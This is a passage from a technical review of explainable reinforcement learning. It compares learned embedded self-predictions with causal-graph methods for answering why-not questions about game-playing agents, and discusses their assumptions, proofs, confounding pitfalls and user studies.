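| Own units lost | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Money left over | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent values A higher by exactly 3.5, which is the sum of the contributions. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the difference in value.

A neural network that combines predictions doesn't give each one a fixed weight, because the effect of one prediction can depend on the others. Suppose the combining function multiplies two predictions, x and y. Action A has x = 3 and y = 2, so its value is 6, while action B has x = 1 and y = 1, so its value is 1. How much of the difference of 5 is due to x depends on which prediction we change first. If we start from B and change x first, x adds 2 and y then adds 3. If we change y first, y adds 1 and x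 then adds 4.

Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues (2017), avoids choosing an order by changing both predictions together. The program moves in a straight line from B's predictions to A's and averages how sensitive the value is to each prediction along the way:

θ_i = ∫₀¹ ∂C(X_B + t(X_A − X_B))/∂X_i dt

X_A and X_B are the lists of predictions for the two actions, and t runs from 0 at B to 1 at A. The average sensitivity θ_i replaces the fixed weight. In the example, the sensitivity to x equals y, which rises from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5. The difference in x is 2, so x contributes 3. The sensitivity to y equals x, which averages 2, and the difference in y is 1, so y contributes 2. The two contributions sum to 5. Lin and colleagues approximate the average with 30 steps along the line.

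Soundness alone doesn't justify this particular division, because all three ways of splitting the difference add up to 5, and so would a fourth that assigned the whole difference to x. The points on the line may also describe futures that no action would produce. For example, the point halfway between a future in which the top base falls and one in which the bottom base falls gives each base a 50% chance of falling. The size of the contributions depends partly on how the combining function behaves at such points.

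### The fewest reasons that outweigh the rest

One of Lin and colleagues' agents has 131 features, so a full list of contributions would overwhelm most people. The minimal sufficient explanation shortens the list to the smallest set of positive contributions that together outweigh all the negative ones. The program finds this set by adding positive contributions, from largest to smallest, until their sum exceeds the total magnitude of the negative ones.

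In the linear example, the negative contributions total 2.5. The first feature contributes 6, which outweighs them on its own, so the short answer is that A destroys more enemy buildings. If the contributions were 4, 3, 1, −5 and −1, the answer would have to include two reasons, because 4 is less than the negative total of 6 but 4 + 3 = 7 is more.

The short answer leaves out disadvantages. For example, someone who hears only about the enemy buildings doesn't learn that A also loses more of the agent's own units. Juozapaitis and colleagues add a second set, the fewest negative contributions that make all the chosen positive ones necessary. In the example with two reasons, this set contains only the −5, because the 4 couldn't outweigh it without the 3. Lin and colleagues use only the positive set, but highlight it in a chart that also shows the other contributions.

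### Performance in three environments

Lin and colleagues tested their agents in CartPole, LunarLander and Tug of War, a two-player game they built in StarCraft II. The Tug of War map has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Before each 30-second wave, a player picks a lane and buys buildings that produce Marines, Immortals or Banelings, each of which beats one of the other types. A player wins by destroying an enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

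| Environment | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 8 or 12 | Whether the cart's position and the pole's angle are safe |
| LunarLander | 8 (main version) | Change in distance, velocity and tilt, use of the engines, safe landing |
| Tug of War | 17 or 131 | Damage to each base by each type of unit, which base ends up weakest |

They compared these agents with two kinds of DQN agent. One had the same two-part network, but its first part wasn't trained to predict features. The other had only the combining network, connected directly to the raw input. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

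In CartPole and LunarLander, the agents all performed about equally well by the end. In Tug of War, the 17-feature agent won nearly 100% of its games and learned more reliably than the DQN agents. The DQN agent with the same two-part network consistently failed to learn when the first part could pass only 17 numbers to the second. Lin and colleagues suspect that this bottleneck was too narrow. If so, training the 17 numbers to predict useful features let the 17-feature agent learn despite the bottleneck, so the explanations didn't reduce performance.

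The researchers also checked the predictions by simulating what followed each action. The errors were small by the end of training in all three environments. However, the test states came from the agent's own games, so the results don't show how accurate the predictions are in situations the agent rarely reaches.

### When learning is guaranteed to work

Lin and colleagues prove that a version of the algorithm that uses tables instead of neural networks finds the best policy with probability 1. Its predictions also come as close as desired to the correct ones for that policy. The proof requires four conditions:

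1. The agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rates shrink neither too fast nor too slowly.
2. The table for the combining function puts similar lists of predictions in the same entry.
3. The features capture everything that matters for the value. If two actions end up in the same entry after an update, their updated values must be equal.
4. The program keeps its targets fixed for long enough between updates.

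The third condition is hard to satisfy. If money affects who wins but the predictions don't reflect it, two actions may share an entry even though one is more likely to lead to a win. The agent then can't learn to prefer the better action.

The second condition can't hold everywhere in a table with more than one entry, because the slightest change can move a prediction on the border between two entries into either one. The proof requires the condition only at the values that the predictions approach, so the result still holds if none of these values lies on a border. The theorem doesn't cover the neural networks in the experiments, but ordinary DQN has no general guarantee either.

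### How explanations exposed flaws

In one Tug of War game, the agent faced an opponent it hadn't trained against. The opponent launched a large attack in the bottom lane. The agent had 1,500 minerals, enough to defend itself, but it bought only one Baneling building there and lost the base and the game.

Lin and colleagues compared this purchase with a larger one in the same lane. The agent had correctly predicted that the larger purchase would defend the bottom lane better. But it also predicted that the small purchase would let its Banelings do more damage in the top lane, and this outweighed the defensive advantage. The researchers found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training, because its only opponent didn't play that way. They recommend training against more varied opponents but don't report whether this fixed the problem.

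They found another flaw by mirroring a CartPole state. With the cart near the right edge and moving right, the agent pushed it left, and the explanation cited the cart's position. In the mirror image the agent should have pushed right, but it pushed left again, towards the left edge, and the explanation cited the pole's angle instead. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent hadn't learned how dangerous that edge was, presumably because it had rarely been there.

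In both cases, the mistake was obvious without an explanation. The explanation was useful because it identified the faulty prediction that led to the mistake, which could help a developer decide what to change in training. The researchers' knowledge of the games helped them pick a revealing comparison.

### What the answer leaves out

People have to design the features. Lin and colleagues argue that this is often worth the effort and that the environment's state variables and reward function usually provide suitable quantities. The features must support both learning and explanation. A single feature equal to the reward would be enough for learning but would explain nothing, while features that are easy to understand may not contain enough information for a good policy.

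The agent must also be trained in this form from the start, so the method can't explain an existing agent. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) makes the same criticism of reward decomposition, which needs an agent and a reward function designed for the purpose.

An explanation can be sound, in that it correctly identifies what influenced the agent's choice, and still rest on a false prediction. For example, the 131-feature agent sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving units, which is impossible.

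The explanation also shows what will differ between two actions but not how the difference comes about. In LunarLander, the agent preferred the main engine to the left one mainly because of its predictions for velocity and landing. Lin and colleagues add that the left engine would speed up a dangerous rotation, but this comes from their own knowledge of the game. They also write that the Tug of War agent was saving money for more Banelings in the top lane, although none of its 17 features records money. A causal chain would include such intermediate steps.

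The answer also doesn't identify what in the current situation led to the choice. The StarCraft agent described earlier waits to attack until it has more than 18 soldiers. If it learned with embedded self-predictions, it could explain that training another soldier leads to more damage than attacking now, but not that it would attack with 19.

### Predicting when the consequences arrive

A general value function adds up everything still to come, so it doesn't show the timing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a predicted damage of 8.1 could mean 8.1 damage now or 10 damage in two steps, since 10 × 0.9² = 8.1.

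Ruggeri and colleagues recover the timing by learning a separate total for each number of steps. If the expected damage without discounting is 5 over three steps and 7 over four, the fourth step should account for 2. The program can learn these totals for an existing policy, including for actions the policy wouldn't choose. However, the policy doesn't use the predictions, so the explanation is no longer tied to how the agent chose.

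The researchers tested the method on a taxi that has to pick up a passenger and may get stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was likely to pick up the passenger after four or five steps. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and reach the passenger only after about 18 steps. The comparison reveals a threshold in the policy, but only because they chose a state on each side of it.

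Ruggeri and colleagues consider the predictions accurate for all actions. The mean squared errors were below 0.001, but the maximum errors were much higher for actions the policy didn't choose, which are the actions people ask about in why-not questions. For the probability of dropping off the passenger, the maximum error averaged 0.12 for chosen actions and 0.44 for the others. For the probability of moving, the averages were 0.28 and 0.78, respectively.

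*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) modifies the agent's estimator to predict each of the next rewards separately. These predictions show when the agent expects a reward and how large it expects the reward to be, but they don't include named features such as damage to a base.

### Do predicted consequences help people?

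Lin and colleagues left user studies to future work, so the evidence from users comes from related methods. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested reward decomposition with 124 people. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) reports that participants in that study understood the agent significantly better than those without explanations only when they saw both the predicted rewards and saliency maps. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the screen that influence the agent.

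Amitai and colleagues' own method plays side-by-side videos of the next few seconds after the agent's chosen action and after its second choice. In two studies with a simulated car, participants had to rank speed, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane by how much the agent valued them. They did better with both the video and the decomposed rewards than with either alone. This task suits reward decomposition because the reward charts show the same types of reward that participants had to rank.

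Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pacman agents to pursue four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. A hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

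| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% |

People shown the predicted rewards did better than guessing mainly because of one goal. They recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, since it was the only one with negative predicted rewards. For the other three goals, they averaged about 30%. Named predictions, such as "ghosts eaten", might have helped more, but the study didn't test them.

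People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy. This weakens studies that rely on people's opinions, such as *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), which presents a contrastive method based on saliency maps. Its participants answered yes or no when asked whether a map matched their own understanding and seemed reasonable. A map that shows the agent's real but surprising reasons could fail this test.

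A contrast may also make an explanation harder to use. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differs from a policy people already know. The complete descriptions generally worked better when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. These results concern whole policies, so they may not apply to a choice between two actions, but they show that leaving out what two options share doesn't always help.

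Studies of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change to get a different outcome, have had mixed results. *ACTER* (2024) showed people car crashes in a driving simulation and asked which action would have prevented them. Participants whose explanations included an alternative action were right 42.59% of the time, compared with 42.22% for those told only which earlier action to change.

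Singh and colleagues had more success with their reverse world model. In their study, a simulated robot failed to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. All 70 participants saw a video and snapshots of the failure, and 37 also saw generated pictures of what the agent had expected. Those 37 were significantly better at identifying the cause. But the researchers had deliberately trained the agent only in the unaltered environment, so participants could find the cause by comparing the pictures with the snapshots. Explaining why an agent prefers one ordinary action to another is harder.

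## What each method presupposes and which questions it can answer

An embedded self-prediction model needs no causal graph, but the agent has to be trained with the model built in. The graph methods can explain an existing agent, but their answers depend on the graph describing the agent's environment accurately.

### What people have to supply

| | Action influence model | Distal explanations | Causal world model | CausalXRL | Embedded self-predictions |
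|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | People | People | People | People | People (the features to predict) |
| Graph | People | People | Independence tests | Regressions | None |
| Equations | Regressions | None (a tree copies the agent's choices) | Neural networks | Sums of regression trees | None (networks predict the features and combine them) |
| Reward terms | Variables without outgoing arrows | Variables without outgoing arrows | People | None | Total reward from the environment |
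| Is the policy consulted? | No | A copy of it | Yes, for later actions | Only through recorded games | Yes, the predictions are part of it |
| Must the agent be retrained? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Actions allowed | A finite list | A finite list | A finite list or continuous values | Any, as the graph has no actions | A finite list |

(The methods of Nashed and colleagues and of Gyevnar and colleagues don't fit this table well. They need a full decision process or a simulator instead of a graph of the environment.)

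People supply the variables in every case, but drawing an action influence graph requires knowing which variables affect which others, while choosing features for embedded self-predictions requires knowing which outcomes matter. Lin and colleagues suggest features for how an episode ends, such as a safe landing, and for what happens before the end. If a quantity has a few meaningful ranges, each range can have a feature that records whether the quantity is in it, and the prediction then indicates how long the quantity will be in that range. Otherwise, the feature records the change at each step, and the prediction is the total change to come.

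The reward terms can also require more knowledge than the table shows. In the causal world model, people write each term as a function of what happens in a step. If they don't know part of the reward function, Yu and colleagues let them add that part as an outcome variable. The causal chain can then reach the reward, but that part of the reward remains unexplained.

Tug of War has a finite set of actions, but it includes thousands of possible purchases. Lin and colleagues' agent can compare any two of them. To build an action influence graph for the same game, someone would first have to group the purchases, for example by lane and unit type.

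### What a graph over state variables assumes

The variables must be meaningful and distinct. If all of an agent's soldiers are marines, "number of soldiers" and "number of marines" always have the same value, and it makes no sense to ask which one causes the enemy's buildings to be destroyed.

The graph must also include every common cause of the variables it links. If an enemy outside the agent's view raids the agent's base and destroys two depots and three marines in the same step, the losses share a cause that the recorded state omits. The causal world model would therefore treat them as independent.

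The arrows have to point from cause to effect. The causal world model and CausalXRL get the directions from time, because their arrows run from one step to the next. In a hand-drawn graph, a person has to choose the directions. More depots allow a larger army, but an agent whose army is close to the limit may also respond by building a depot, so a regression of army size on depots mixes the two effects. The quality of the fit can't be used to determine the direction either, since a straight line between two variables fits equally well both ways.

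The data must include the relevant actions in comparable situations. If an agent builds a depot exactly when it has at least 400 minerals, its money determines whether it builds one, so the action doesn't vary when a test holds money fixed. Yu and colleagues added noise to their lunar lander's policy when they collected data, which helps with this problem. Their graph is missing an arrow from workers to money, which shows what can happen when an agent explores too little.

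Finally, the reward has to depend on named variables. In a game where the agent is rewarded only for winning, every causal chain would end in "win", so the goal would be the same in every explanation.

Leaving an arrow out of the graph is also an assumption. Yu and colleagues describe an action influence model as having one equation for every pair of an action and a variable. For the StarCraft II agent, four actions and nine variables make 36 pairs. Madumal and colleagues' graph has equations for only five of them, so they assume that in the other 31 the action does not affect the variable. At least one of these assumptions is wrong, because the agent can lose soldiers when it attacks.

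### How accurate predictions can hide a missing variable

Consider a simplified game in which marines depend only on money. Each marine costs 50 minerals, and the agent spends everything it has on marines over the next minute. Depots and barracks are free and don't affect the number of marines. The agent builds a depot when it is rich and a barracks when it is poor, and each case makes up half of the recordings:

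| Money | Action | New depots | Marines a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Build supply depot | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | Build barracks | 0 | 2 |

Someone draws a graph with an arrow from depots to marines but leaves out money. The regression then finds

marines = 2 + 8 × new depots

This equation predicts every recorded case perfectly, although a depot adds no marines. The 8 appears because the agent has 400 more minerals when it builds a depot, and 400/50 = 8.

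When a user asks a rich agent why it built a depot and not a barracks, the program changes the number of new depots from 1 to 0 and generates the explanation that a depot leads to ten marines and a barracks to only two. This is false, because 500 minerals buy ten marines either way. If the user asks a poor agent why it didn't build a depot, the same equation implies that the agent made a mistake and ended up with eight fewer marines.

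More recordings of this agent would only confirm the equation. The prediction scores for action influence models, distal explanations and CausalXRL all come from the agent's own play, so they can't rule out errors of this kind.

Adding money to the graph isn't enough, because the agent is rich exactly when it builds a depot. The equation above and the correct one, marines = money/50, therefore fit the data equally well. Choosing between them requires recordings of a rich agent building a barracks or a poor one building a depot.

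If a coin flip chose the building, the agent would average six marines after either one, and the regression would correctly estimate that a depot has no effect, even without money in the graph. But it would always predict six marines and be wrong by four every time, so it would predict much worse than the equation that gets the effect wrong.

The error arises because the graph leaves out a variable that the agent uses to choose its actions. An agent can respond only to its inputs, its memory of earlier inputs and chance, so anyone drawing a graph can list the agent's inputs and check which ones are missing. Yu and colleagues assume in their proof that the policy depends only on the recorded state variables. The check doesn't reveal hidden causes that affect two state variables directly, like the raid on the base.

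Embedded self-predictions are less prone to this error. People choose what the network predicts, but its input is the agent's full state, so it can still use money if the agent can observe it. Lin and colleagues' agent also takes some random actions during training, which provides a few cases of a rich agent building a barracks. Predictions for these rare cases may still be poor.

### One question, three answers

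Suppose a StarCraft agent has one supply depot, three barracks and four soldiers, and builds a second depot. A user asks, "Why a supply depot and not barracks?" The answers below are illustrations with invented predictions, not program output. The first is based on simulating both actions, because the published definition doesn't provide a fair comparison. The second uses the thresholds of the published decision tree.

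| Method | Constructed answer |
|---|---|
| Action influence model | Building a depot and then training leads to 12 soldiers, while building a barracks and then training leads to nine. More soldiers destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. |
| Distal explanation | The agent has three barracks and would have built another if it had two or fewer. The depot enables it to train soldiers, and its goal is to destroy the enemy's units and buildings. |
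| Embedded self-prediction model | The agent expects to destroy five more enemy units if it builds the depot, which adds 10 to the depot's value. It also expects to lose two more soldiers, which subtracts 4. It therefore values the depot more highly by 6. |

The first answer is about the game, so it would be wrong if the equations attributed the effect of money to depots. Someone could check it by continuing the match from this state many times with each building and counting the soldiers. Even if the numbers are correct, they might not explain why the agent chose a depot, since it may build one whenever it has ten workers.

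The distal explanation is mainly about the policy. The explanation would be wrong if the agent still built a depot when it had only two barracks. Its claim about training would be wrong if the agent had room for more soldiers anyway.

The third answer is about how the agent values the two actions. Because the contributions always add up to the difference in value, Lin and colleagues call such explanations certificates for the agent's preferences. An action influence model offers no such guarantee, and its equations may favour the barracks. If the depot actually leads to fewer destroyed units, the agent's expectation was mistaken, but the answer still describes that expectation correctly.

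All three answers can be true at once. A disagreement between the first and the third would be particularly useful to a developer. If the graph's equations predict more soldiers after a barracks, while the agent predicts that it will destroy more units after a depot, the equations may be wrong or the agent may have learned something false. Playing out both building choices would help find the error.

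### Counterfactuals or forecasts?

Madumal and colleagues call their answers to why-not questions "counterfactual". A strict counterfactual also depends on what actually happened, as in the umbrella example. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" By contrast, "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" can be answered with a forecast alone.

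A forecast and a counterfactual can give very different answers. Suppose the enemy attacks early in 20% of matches, and the agent can't tell in advance which ones. The agent wins with a depot unless the attack comes early, and with a barracks only if it does. In one match, the agent builds a depot and loses. A forecast from the moment of the decision gives the barracks a 20% chance of winning. But because the agent lost with a depot, the attack must have come early, so it would certainly have won this match with a barracks.

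An action influence model can only forecast what would happen under another action. Madumal and colleagues write that setting all state variables to their current values makes the external variables irrelevant. This is true as long as every variable keeps its observed value. But to answer a why-not question, the program recomputes the variables that come after the alternative action, and these can depend on hidden conditions such as the timing of the enemy's attack. The regression uses the average effect of these conditions, and the program doesn't infer them from what happened. Its forecast is guaranteed to match what would have happened in that episode only if chance plays no role and the state includes everything relevant.

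A forecast is more appropriate than a counterfactual for explaining a choice. The agent had no information that the attack would come early, so the fact that building a barracks would have won can't have influenced its decision. But someone who wants to know why the agent lost needs the counterfactual.

Yu and colleagues' definition of a contrastive explanation combines the two. It compares what happened after the chosen action with a simulation of the alternative. Suppose the model predicts eight marines after a depot and five after a barracks. The agent builds the depot but ends up with only six marines because of an unexpected raid. The definition compares six with five, so the depot's advantage seems to be one marine. A strict counterfactual would include the raid in both cases. If the raid would have reduced the count by two either way, the comparison is six with three, an advantage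 of three marines. However, the data cannot show that the raid would have had the same effect, because nobody can observe the same match with both buildings.

Zhang and colleagues also say that their local models support counterfactual reasoning. But the average effects on the arrows are also forecasts, and they reveal little about hidden conditions in a particular match.

The distal method uses "counterfactual" in another sense, as Saulières also does, to mean a change to the input that changes the model's output. In the example above, the change is from three barracks to two. The decision tree has no hidden conditions to infer, so this is a real counterfactual about the tree, though not necessarily about the agent. The change leaves out how the agent would have come to have two barracks. In a match with one fewer barracks, the agent might have had more money or more soldiers, which could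 also have changed its choice.

Embedded self-predictions are forecasts too. Lin and colleagues call their explanations contrastive, which is accurate.

### The case for graphs and the case for learned contrasts

The best reason to use a graph is that it shows a mechanism. Someone who hears that a depot leads to more destroyed units can follow the arrows and see that the effect depends on training soldiers and then attacking. They can then infer that the depot won't help if either step is blocked.

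People can also use a graph to answer questions about changes the agent has never tried or can't make. For example, if a game update let each depot support twice as many soldiers, someone could replace the equation for training and leave the rest of the model unchanged, whereas an agent with embedded self-predictions would have to learn new predictions through play. Users can also ask about variables the agent doesn't control, such as the number of enemy barracks. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their local models in reverse to find which feature to change, and by how much, to reach a target value.

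But these answers also depend most on the assumptions. In the simplified game, the false equation perfectly fit everything the agent had done but failed on questions about anything else. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which causal models generalised better to new situations than models where every input can affect every output, but they don't test this with their own model.

The main argument for learned contrasts is that they are tied to the agent's own values, so they are better for finding out what an agent has learned, including its mistakes. A perfectly accurate causal graph of the environment can still fail to show that the agent overestimates one type of unit. Self-predictions also don't require deciding which variables cause which. However, users can compare only actions available to the agent.

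Learned contrasts of this kind aren't available for an agent that someone else has already trained. In that case, a graph is better if the user wants to understand the game, and a surrogate tree is better if they want to know when the agent would act differently.

One could also use both approaches on the same agent. The self-predictions would identify the expected consequence that decided the choice, and a graph would show how the action could lead to it. Lin and colleagues propose a related extension based on general value function networks, in which some predictions serve as features for others. For example, a prediction of how many soldiers the agent will have could help predict how many units will be destroyed. This would add intermediate steps to the explanation, although one prediction can be useful for another even when the two quantities have no causal link.

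### No direct comparison

None of the papers on these five methods experimentally compares a causal graph with a learned contrastive model. Lin and colleagues don't mention action influence models in their review of related work.

The closest thing to a comparison is a checklist in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. It records which of ten concepts found in people's explanations also appear in those generated by earlier methods. Reward decomposition, the predecessor of embedded self-predictions, gets four ticks, action influence models get eight, and distal explanations get nine. But the researchers chose the concepts from their own study and scored their own methods. They also gave reward decomposition no tick for contrast, although the same paper says it explains why one action has an advantage over another. The checklist doesn't measure whether any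 of the explanations are true or help people.

A fair experiment would have to use an agent with embedded self-predictions, because a causal graph can be drawn for that agent too. Researchers could give the agent a false expectation, for example by training it against an opponent that never attacks early. Participants would then see either the self-predictions or the graph and try to identify the fault. In a second task, they could predict what would happen after a change to the rules. The self-predictions should help more in the first task and the graph in the second.
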